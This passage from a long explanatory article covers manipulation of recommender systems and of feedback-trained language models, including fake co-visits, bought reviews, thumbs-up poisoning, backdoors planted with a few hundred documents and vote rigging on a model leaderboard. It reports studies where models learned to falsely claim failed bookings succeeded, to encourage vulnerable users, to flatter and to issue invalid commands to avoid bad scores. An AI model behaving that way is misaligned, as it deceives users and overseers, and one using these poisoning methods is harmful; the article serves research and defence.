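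Capping each account's influence doesn't solve this, because Eve's total influence still grows with the number of accounts she opens. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which designs a shared knowledge base for AI agents, gives every newcomer the minimum weight and raises it as others approve the newcomer's contributions. But enough newcomers can together outweigh established members, and a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker.

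A system can base ratings on the money accounts spend rather than on the number of accounts. *Anduin* (2026) describes a reputation system for marketplaces where AI agents buy services from one another. The system traces payments between buyers and providers, and the paper proves that an attacker who pays $m$ dollars to honest providers can raise her own rating by at most $m$, however many accounts she spreads the money over. This method doesn't carry over to a film site where rating is free, because there are no payments to trace.

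## What happened on real platforms

MovieLens was a live site as well as a source of test data, and Lam and Riedl searched it for real shilling attacks on new films. They found none, but this is weak evidence about other sites because hardly any detectors existed in 2004 and a film's backers have little reason to cheat on a university site that sells nothing.

Manipulators had more to gain on shopping sites. Besides the two cases of abuse at Amazon, Lam and Riedl cite eBay, where some users bought good feedback from other members to improve their reputations. Yan and Van Roy cite a news report headlined "Amazon blushes over sex link gaffe". In December 2002, Amazon's page for a Christian book by the television evangelist Pat Robertson was recommending a sex manual for gay men. Such features link pages that the same people visit, so a prankster could create a link like this without rating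 anything.

### Real fraudulent reviews

Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, studied reviews that real people had apparently written to deceive. They used Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants and Amazon reviews of beauty and health products. They counted a Yelp user as fraudulent if Yelp's filter had rejected at least one of the user's reviews. They had no such labels for Amazon, so they counted a user there as fraudulent if the user had given four or five stars in a review that at most 40% of voters found helpful. That rule probably catches some honest people who write poor reviews.

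They trained a matrix factorization recommender on all the ratings, trained it again without the fraudulent users, and compared the two versions' predictions for genuine users. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The last column is the share of genuine users whose recommendations were worse when the data included the fraudulent users.

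| Data | Users | Fraudulent users | Ratings per user | Error with fraud | Error without | Prediction shift | Genuine users worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 3.3% | 1.5 | 0.871 | 0.901 | 0.122 | 0.7% |
| Amazon health | 311,636 | 4.1% | 1.4 | 1.056 | 1.053 | 0.047 | 5.6% |
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 1.124 | 1.125 | 0.150 | 4% |
| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 20.3% | 1.9 | 1.039 | 1.034 | 0.133 | 26.6% |

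Removing the fraudulent users barely changed the prediction error, and on the beauty data it made the predictions worse. The prediction shift was at most 0.15 stars. Shrestha and colleagues compare this with shifts of 0.5 to 1.5 stars in simulated attacks, and doubt that such a small shift would promote or demote a product.

There are several possible reasons for the gap. In a simulation, the researcher knows the target and averages the shift over that item alone. Nobody knows which products the real fraudsters wanted to push, so the average here probably includes many that the fraudsters never targeted. The data also had fewer than two ratings per user, which gives collaborative filtering little to compare, whether a profile is genuine or fake. The fraudsters may not have been aiming at a recommender at all, since Yelp and Amazon show star ratings to everyone who opens a page.

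The average shift was small, but the effect varied between users. Shrestha and colleagues gave each user a reliability score, which measures how closely the user's ratings match what a product deserves, usually the majority opinion among genuine users. Removing the fraud most benefited genuine users at the two ends of this scale. Their explanation is that fraud does most harm to people whose ratings differ most from the fraudsters'. Crude fraudsters contradict the majority and so harm people who agree with it, while careful ones imitate the majority and harm people with unusual tastes.

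Shrestha and colleagues attribute the 26.6% figure for restaurants to the large share of fraud in that data. But a smaller share of genuine users were worse off in the hotel data than in the health data, even though the hotel data had over three times the share of fraudulent users. Removing a fifth of all users would also improve some people's predictions and worsen others' by chance. Removing the same number of genuine users instead would have shown how much of the 26.6% was due to fraud. The researchers also used their own recommender, so the results don't show what Yelp or Amazon recommended.

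### Planting false histories

A few researchers have attacked live services. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) manipulated recommendations on YouTube and Amazon and results in Google's personalized search by altering the victim's own history, without using fake profiles. For example, when a victim opened a web page that the attacker controlled, hidden code made the victim's browser send requests to YouTube, which recorded them as videos the victim had watched.

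YouTube's recommendations depended on co-visits, meaning how often people who watched one video also watched another. Researchers promoted a video by planting related videos in the victim's history. They tested this on new accounts with 100 popular channels, opening 114 test videos for each channel. The promoted channel took both personalized places in the suggestion list every time.

The attack also worked for a new video made by Xing and colleagues, after volunteers had watched it about 65 times together with another of the researchers' videos. It was less reliable on accounts with long histories. Of 22 volunteers, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. Xing and colleagues didn't measure how long the effect lasted, but they found that YouTube still based recommendations on videos watched two weeks earlier.

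When the intended product was a best-seller, a forged page visit or search put it on the victim's Amazon home page about 78% of the time. Obscure products were harder to promote because fewer shoppers had bought them together with other products.

Google's results depended on recent searches and on the long-term record. Planting a few recent searches moved up 729 of 2,136 web pages. Pages that started below the first page of results counted only if they reached it. The effect lasted for four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first. Planting 25 searches to change the long-term record worked less often, moving up 17% of pages already on the first page and bringing less than 1% of lower-ranked pages onto it. But these gains usually lasted. In a test of 100 successful cases, 72% of the pages were still in their better position after 60 more searches.

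These attacks took few resources, but each one affected only the person whose browser the attacker had used. A service can block them by accepting only requests that carry a code issued by its own pages, but it then loses some of the data it collects from other sites.

### Faking co-visits

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the recommendations that everyone sees, such as a list of items that people also viewed. A simple recommender of this kind scores a pair of items by

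$$s_{i,j}=\frac{w_{i,j}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the total visits to each item. It then lists the items with the highest scores, leaving out any whose popularity is below a threshold.

Suppose a popular book has 10,000 visits, and the last book on its list has 5,000 visits, 500 of them co-visits with the popular book. Eve's book has 100 visits and no co-visits with the popular book. If Eve opens both pages in the same session 12 times, her book's score becomes 12/(10,012 × 112), or about 0.0000107. The last book's score is now 500/(10,012 × 5,000), or about 0.0000100, so Eve's book replaces it. As with ratings, obscure items are the easiest to push, provided they are popular enough to pass the threshold.

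An attacker with a limited number of fake co-visits has to choose which items' recommendation lists to attack and how many co-visits to use on each. Yang and colleagues solved this as an optimization problem. They also accounted for differences in what the attacker can see, since YouTube shows how many views each video has, while Amazon and eBay show only the recommendation lists. An attacker can estimate the missing numbers by creating a test item and adding co-visits until it appears on a list.

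Yang and colleagues reported that their attack worked on real services, including YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They chose items to attack, added fake co-visits, waited 48 to 72 hours and checked the recommendation lists, repeating this for about 21 days. As defenses, they suggested that sites show rounded popularity figures, such as "3500+ views" for a video with 3,827, and count co-visits only from registered users.

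Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, tested fake co-visits on YouTube, on the shopping site Taobao, on Yelp and on 360 App Market, a Chinese app store. For each target item, they picked a similar partner item whose recommendation list didn't already include the target. An automated program then visited both items in sessions that were one minute apart on average. Most runs lasted a week. They ran the program logged out to try to change the list for everybody, and logged in to try to change it for the account in use.

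| Service | Pairs tested in each mode | Target appeared for everyone | Target appeared for the logged-in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 50 | 41 | 44 |
| Taobao | 50 | 15 | 22 |
| YouTube | 100 | 7 | 68 (average of nine accounts) |
| Yelp | 50 | 0 | 2 |

Most successes came early. Four of the seven on YouTube came on the first day. The partner videos in those seven pairs averaged 75,700 views, compared with 2.4 million for all 100, so less popular videos were probably easier to attack.

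Another test on YouTube came closer to a shilling attack. Nine accounts commented on and liked both videos in each of 100 pairs, and 15 of the targets then appeared in the list shown to everyone. This success rate was twice that of a week of anonymous visits, and the method worked for videos with millions of views.

Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group of unattacked pairs. Because they chose similar items, YouTube might have linked some of the pairs without the attack. This matters little for the result of 41 out of 50 on the app store, but a good deal for 7 or 15 out of 100. They also don't report how long the targets stayed on the lists after the attack ended.

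The failure on Yelp is surprising, since Yang and colleagues had reported success there three years earlier. Yelp may have improved its defences, or Yang and colleagues may have chosen their items better.

### The market for fake reviews

Most documented fraud is about the ratings and reviews that people read. If Eve raises her book's displayed average from 4.1 to 4.8 stars, more visitors to its page may buy it, even if the site never recommends it to anyone. In a shilling attack, by contrast, the rating matters because of what the algorithm does with it. A fake review can do both, because it may persuade people to buy and their genuine purchases then become data for the recommender. (Votes on a public leaderboard of language models are another displayed rating that people can manipulate.)

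*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private groups on Facebook and other sites where sellers buy reviews of their Amazon products. The researchers recorded by hand which products sellers were recruiting reviewers for, then tracked those products' ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices on Amazon. The products were of many kinds, and some already had many reviews and high average ratings, so the buyers weren't only new sellers.

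Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating and number of reviews. The effect on sales is harder to establish, because a seller might buy reviews and cut prices in the same week. To isolate the effect of the purchased reviews, He and colleagues used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy, as they explain in a shorter overview of the work, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. They found that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many customers had bought products they didn't like.

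Reviewers in such groups are usually real customers. They buy the product, and the seller refunds them after the review appears, so counting only buyers' ratings doesn't stop this. Their other ratings may also be honest, which would give a detector that judges whole profiles less evidence of manipulation than a script-generated profile would.

People can also buy transactions, views and subscribers. *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015) monitored five markets daily for two months where sellers on Taobao paid people to carry out fake transactions. More than 11,000 sellers posted 219,165 of these tasks. Xing and colleagues found 40,000 YouTube views on sale for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30.

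Some of this trade does target algorithms. *Detecting Crowdturfing 'Add to Favorites' Activities in Online Shopping* describes sellers who pay people to search for an item, browse, click on it and add it to their favourites, because many shopping search engines rank items partly by favourites. Most of these workers are ordinary shoppers the rest of the time. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks link a low-quality product to a popular one so that the recommender shows them together. The attack resembles the fake co-visits that Yang and colleagues tested four years earlier.

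### How many fake reviews platforms remove

Amazon (2024) reported blocking more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. The company reported more than 275 million for 2024. For 2025, it says only that it blocked "hundreds of millions", so outsiders can't tell whether the number rose or fell.

Amazon's totals count reviews it blocked before shoppers saw them, so they don't show how many fake reviews got through. An increase could mean more fraud, a better detector or a stricter one. The totals also include an unknown number of genuine reviews blocked by mistake. If 1% of the reviews blocked in 2024 were genuine, Amazon blocked about 2.75 million genuine reviews that year.

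Amazon's detector uses information that most academic detectors lack, such as links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history. Amazon says it uses review data going back to 1995. An attacker could copy the rating habits of genuine users perfectly and still be caught for signing in to 50 accounts from one computer. The accuracy of detectors that use only ratings is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of Amazon's.

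Platforms also pursue the brokers who sell reviews. Amazon says that in 2024 its investigators acted against thousands of people and businesses that tried to solicit fake reviews. That October, Amazon and Google each announced a lawsuit against the website Bigboostup.com.

### The law on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, pursued fake reviews before it had a specific rule about them. In 2019 it settled a case against Cure Encapsulations, a company that had paid a website to post Amazon reviews of a weight-loss supplement. The company's owner was worried about the rating that shoppers would see. According to the FTC, he had told the website that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell.

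The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect in October 2024, prohibits businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, including reviews generated by AI. It also prohibits paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, so it covers both pushing and nuking. A star rating counts as a review even without text. Businesses that knowingly break the rule can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

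The rule mostly concerns signals that the public can see. Besides covering reviews, it bans buying or selling fake followers, views and similar measures of social media influence when a business uses them to mislead people. Fake co-visits change a count that only the platform sees, so they appear to fall outside these provisions, although the FTC could still argue that they break the general ban on deceptive business practices.

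### Why evidence about production recommenders is scarce

Companies know the most about attacks on their recommenders, but they rarely publish data on attacks and detection. Aditya Chichani, an engineer at Walmart, discusses the reasons in *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Data Skeptic. Attackers could use the data, and publishing it might also make customers trust the recommendations less.

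Researchers have large public sets of reviews, including some released by Amazon, which *IndirectAD* notes are also available to attackers. But these data sets generally don't identify the fake profiles, so Shrestha and colleagues had to rely on Yelp's filter and on helpfulness votes. The data sets also rarely record which recommendations people saw, so a researcher who finds a suspicious group of reviews usually can't tell whether it changed anyone's recommendations.

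Outsiders could test an attack on a live site, but a successful one would mislead real customers and harm honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept their experiments small and used a few accounts they had created. They suspected that fake comments might work on Yelp, where fake co-visits had failed, but didn't try this because the comments could have misled people.

Even a permitted experiment is hard to interpret from outside, because a large site may combine several algorithms with its own commercial choices. When Zhang and colleagues planted items in an account's history on Taobao, none of their 50 targets appeared under "You may like", and they concluded that Taobao used that space for products it wanted to promote. The attack might have failed because the algorithm was robust, or because the algorithm had no influence on that list.

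The cases that become public are a biased sample. People noticed the link between Pat Robertson's book and a sex manual because it was absurd. If Eve gets her fantasy novel recommended to fantasy readers, they have no reason to suspect anything.

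## How much a few users can change a feedback-trained language model

ChatGPT users can rate its answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If OpenAI trains a later version on those ratings, one person's opinion can affect the answers that everyone else gets. Suppose Eve wants ChatGPT to recommend her fantasy novel. She can't edit the model, but she can ask it for fantasy novels every day and give a thumbs up to the answers that mention hers. Whether this works depends on what OpenAI does with her ratings.

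### From a thumbs up to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The developer then turns it into an assistant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on ideal answers from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

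Some of the feedback a company collects from users is explicit, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two answers. Some is implicit, such as whether a programmer keeps the code that a model suggested.

The company also has to filter the feedback, because much of it reflects one person's needs. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has given honest feedback that would be wrong for most other people. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model decide which complaints and corrections from real conversations should apply to everybody who asks the same question. The model kept 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

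Language models were much worse at recognizing a successful correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real conversations in which a revision made with the user's feedback fixed the problem and one made without it did not. A strong model comparing the two revisions preferred the successful one in only 34% to 54% of cases. A company that let a model overrule user feedback would probably lose many honest corrections.

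Companies often use the remaining feedback to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, including answers that nobody has rated, so a dishonest rating can affect more than the answer it was attached to.

A company can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the ratings. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does this with thumbs up and thumbs down. For a rating $f$ of one answer, training tries to reduce

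$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z)\big),\qquad r=\log\frac{p}{p_0}$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, $p$ is the probability that the model gives this answer, and $p_0$ is that probability before training. The term $z$ measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have drifted overall, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, $r$ and $z$ are both zero, so the quantity is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and we ignore the drift, doubling the probability of an answer with a thumbs up lowers the quantity to 0.483, and so does halving the probability of an answer with a thumbs down. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works similarly, but it needs pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

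Neither method accounts for who gave a rating. Unless the company limits each person's influence beforehand, 200 ratings from Eve count as much as one rating from each of 200 people. The company then releases the updated model to all its users.

### Which deployed systems learn from their users

OpenAI and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, have both described training models on feedback from the people using them.

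| System | Feedback | How often the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs up and thumbs down, alongside other reward signals | Five major updates in the year to May 2025 |
| Cursor Tab | Whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions | Repeatedly during the day |
| Cursor Composer | How users respond to its work on their code | As often as every five hours |

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor regards its approach as unusual because most other companies train on fixed data sets or paid work.

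Composer is Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each training cycle begins with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns these interactions into reward signals, updates the model, tests it for obvious deterioration and releases it. In one comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

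These systems update at very different speeds. A dishonest rating from Eve could affect Composer the same day, but a few hours later another update would begin training on new feedback. At OpenAI's pace in 2025, she might have waited months for an effect, which might then have lasted for months.

The volume of feedback should make her task harder, because two hundred ratings would be 0.00005% of a day's requests to Cursor Tab. Jackson and colleagues also note that their signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress, which suggests a few odd ratings would usually have little effect. But they don't report how much any one user contributes, and neither does OpenAI.

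### Feedback that changed a model without an attacker

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

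The update had introduced a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal pulled the model towards agreement and helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that user feedback can change a deployed model, but it doesn't show by how much. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. It published no test of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback alone.

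OpenAI's checks also failed to stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It had no test for sycophancy before release. A change in what the model says about one fantasy novel would presumably be harder to notice than this change in its manner towards everybody.

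Feedback can also change how a model treats one group of people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Marcus Williams, the first author, is not the Williams of the DePaul experiments.) They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. A second language model simulated the users and rated the first model's answers. The researchers then used KTO to update the first model on those ratings, and repeated the cycle.

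Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training rounds. A booking assistant learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, because the simulated users couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings when told about it. In therapy-like conversations, some users rewarded the model for encouraging their worst impulses. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and encouraged them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

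The simulation made these users easier to recognize than real people would be, because the researchers had written signs of gullibility into their backgrounds. Still, a small minority's feedback could plausibly have a large effect this way. The other 98% of ratings don't correct the behaviour if it never appears in the conversations being rated.

Sometimes the way a company records feedback creates the problem. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so an invalid command could never earn a bad score. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

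*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found that a few misread reactions could do lasting damage to a very small model. Each experimental model worked for one simulated user during the day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased that user. One version mistook polite remarks about failed shopping tasks for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts in the training data had a correlation of −0.81 with the final result.

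In a customer service test where customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. The models tested had at most 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and served one person each, so no other users' feedback diluted the mistakes. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that millions of people share.

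### One user and a few hundred ratings

The closest published experiment to Eve's plan is *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which tests an attack on the feedback. The attacker can write prompts and rate answers, like any ordinary user, but can't write the answers or touch the training process.

This restriction seems severe, because a model will rarely, without prompting, make the false claim that an attacker wants to reward. To get around it, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when it produces the false one. An even chance is close to ideal for the attacker, because there would be nothing to reward if the model never gave the false answer, and a reward couldn't make the answer more likely if the model always gave it.

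Zephyr-7B-beta, the open model with 7 billion parameters used in the main experiments, complied with the prompt and gave the false statement 68% of the time, so an attacker would need about 300 prompts to collect 200 false answers. Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model, gave it 47% of the time. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, although the researchers only prompted GPT-5 and didn't train it.

They then trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. Afterwards they asked the trained model about the same subjects without the instruction to choose at random. The multiple-choice questions offered one true or safe answer and one the attacker had promoted.

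| What the attacker promoted | Chosen before the attack | Chosen after the attack | Result with open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim that an invented animal exists | 5% | 51% to 65% | The model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | The model kept its original answers |
| Code that skips a security check | – | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

For the invented animal, the higher figure comes from prompts that also included the question whose answer the attacker wanted to influence. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who watched only such scores would have seen nothing wrong.

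The researchers also tested an attacker with direct access to the training data. At the same 10% share, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Training on preferences can therefore change what a model presents as fact, as well as its tone. The ordinary user's difficulty seems to come mostly from having to add the claim indirectly.

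In multiple-choice questions about the news, the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred dishonest ratings had a statistically significant effect. When 10,000 ordinary ratings were added, reducing the attacker's share to about 1%, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

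The open-ended tests are closer to how people use an assistant, and the attacks had less effect in them. The model's answers about the animal and the news didn't change even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, the model repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. The code attack probably worked better because the model could already write the insecure version, and training only had to make it more likely. Eve's plan may be more like the code attack if the model can already describe her book, and more like the animal attack otherwise.

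When trained with DPO instead of KTO, the model gave the promoted answer to 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% to 65%. Their results support the narrower claim that the weakness isn't unique to KTO.

They call the changes persistent, and the promoted answers appeared in new conversations that contained nothing from the attacker's prompts. But the tests came after only one training run, so it isn't clear whether another update on fresh feedback would remove the effect.

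The attack was also never tested on a real service. The researchers assembled the ratings themselves, used small open models and couldn't test the filters that companies may have. Above all, the attacker's share of the feedback was never much below 1%, whereas 100 dishonest ratings on a service that trains on ten million would be 0.001%.

### Fixed numbers of poisoned documents

It is also unclear whether a larger training set protects a model from other kinds of data poisoning, and the best evidence comes from pretraining. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

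The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, or about 420,000 tokens. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, as an earlier study assumed, they would have needed about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

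The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to feedback training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when they included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

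There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 to Eve. A rare trigger phrase probably makes the attack easier, since the clean data contain nothing that contradicts the backdoor. Questions about fantasy novels are common, so other people's ratings would compete with hers. The attacker in these experiments also wrote the poisoned text, whereas Eve can only rate what the model writes. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers didn't test whether those planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

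Several groups have poisoned preference data directly. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor by corrupting the comparisons used to train a reward model, and Fu and colleagues built a set of standard tests for such attacks. Hillel and colleagues point out that these studies usually let the attacker write both the prompt and the answers. Souly and colleagues add that such work often reports the poisoned share of the data without varying the amount of clean data. A percentage from one small data set can't show how many ratings an attacker would need in a large one.

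Hillel and colleagues tested realistic feedback at shares of about 1% or more, while Souly and colleagues tested very small shares of text that the attacker had written. Neither experiment shows whether an attack with a few hundred ratings among many millions would work, since that attacker could only give ratings and would supply a very small share of the data.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

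The closest counterpart to a shilling attack changes a model's rank without changing the model. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names and uses all the votes to rank them. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so developers have a motive to cheat, as authors do with best-seller lists.

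To calculate the ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $A$ a score $\xi_A$ such that

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}}$$

The scores are the ones that best fit the votes. For example, a model that wins 75% of its contests against another has a score about 1.1 higher.

An attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple program trained on the words different models use to answer the same prompt could recognize a chosen model with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then used 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who voted for that model whenever it appeared.

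| Change in rank | Genuine votes the model had | Dishonest votes needed | Prompts the attacker had to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes. The attacker needs far more prompts than votes, since the site picks the two models at random. With about 130 models, each appears in roughly 1.5% of contests.

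Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can also raise a model's rank by voting in contests that don't include it. Suppose model T has won 75% of its contests with model C, and T's rival B has won 800 of 1,000 contests with C. T and B have never been compared directly. The ranking formula puts B above T because B has done better against C. If an attacker adds 67 votes for C over B, B's share falls to just under 75%, and T moves ahead with no new votes on its own answers.

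When the simulated attacker knew the models' identities, casting 20,000 votes this way, a little over 1% of the total, raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. The 20,000 votes correspond to the last column of the table because the attacker votes in nearly every contest. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and a program that had to guess their identities, the average gain was three to five places.

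In November 2026, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues repeated this kind of attack in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using a public set of about 100,000 votes for 55 models. Many of the models needed fewer than 2,000 votes to move up two or three places. With up to 10,000 votes, 23 models could rise more than ten places, and the largest gain was 20.

They also found ways to cheat without guessing which model wrote an answer. Cheaters can write prompts that suit the favoured model, for instance in a language it handles unusually well, and then vote honestly. They can also enter extra copies of a model that loses to the favoured model but beats the favoured model's rivals. Adding ten such copies moved one model from 19th place to 4th. Combining all the methods raised one model by up to 45 places.

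Scores near the top of the ranking can be so close that a handful of votes may decide the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two particular votes out of 57,477 replaced the top model on Chatbot Arena with another version of GPT-4. The study searched for the most influential votes to remove, but an attacker can only add votes, so two is not an estimate of how many an attack would need. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that a much cruder attack, making 10% of the votes dishonest, moved each of three test models by more than four places.

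All these attacks were simulated on stored votes, and most of the simulations left out Chatbot Arena's protections, such as its checks for bots. In early 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates how many forged votes a ranking can withstand. If one model wins 5,500 of 10,000 contests with another, about 1,000 forged votes for the loser would make them level. The paper's method would guarantee the result against only about 700, because it also has to allow for chance. On 1.8 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, the rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when the method was used to certify all the pairs at once, it couldn't confirm that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even if every vote was genuine.

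## Which lessons carry over to language models

None of the experiments on language models reproduced the conditions of a shilling attack, so the relevance of the recommender research depends on how similar the two kinds of system are. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) comes closest to making this comparison. It observes that a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of options can be used to personalize recommendations or train a language model, and that asking people for preferences makes tampering possible. The table below extends this by combining findings from both fields, and its row-by-row comparison is an inference.

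| Part | Recommender | Feedback-trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Has a rating history that the algorithm compares with other people's | Supplies ratings to a common pool |
| Unit of influence | A fake profile, mostly filler ratings | One rating of one answer |
| Target | An item in a fixed catalogue | A kind of answer to an open-ended set of questions |
| Weighting | Similarity to each user or item | The company's filters and the weight it gives each reward signal |
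| Who is affected | People whose neighbours or similar items change | Potentially everyone who uses the updated model |
| Retraining | At once, or at the next recomputation | Every few hours for Cursor Composer, every few months for ChatGPT in 2025 |
| What the attacker sees | Recommendation lists, and often average ratings | Answers that vary from one attempt to the next |

The biggest difference is in how ratings are weighted. In a recommender system, a fake profile needs filler ratings to resemble a target user and so influence that user's recommendations, whereas a thumbs up on a language model's response needs none. Small attacks on recommenders are powerful because fake profiles can fill the target's neighbourhood of similar users and displace honest ones. Language model training has no such neighbourhood, so an attacker's ratings add to the honest ones without displacing them.

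Eve also gets less information from a language model than from a shop, where she can open a page and see whether her novel is on a list. If a model recommends her novel in 5% of its answers, she would have to ask about 430 times before an update and another 430 times after it to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 10%. Even then, she couldn't tell whether her ratings had caused the rise.

### Why the precedent may not apply

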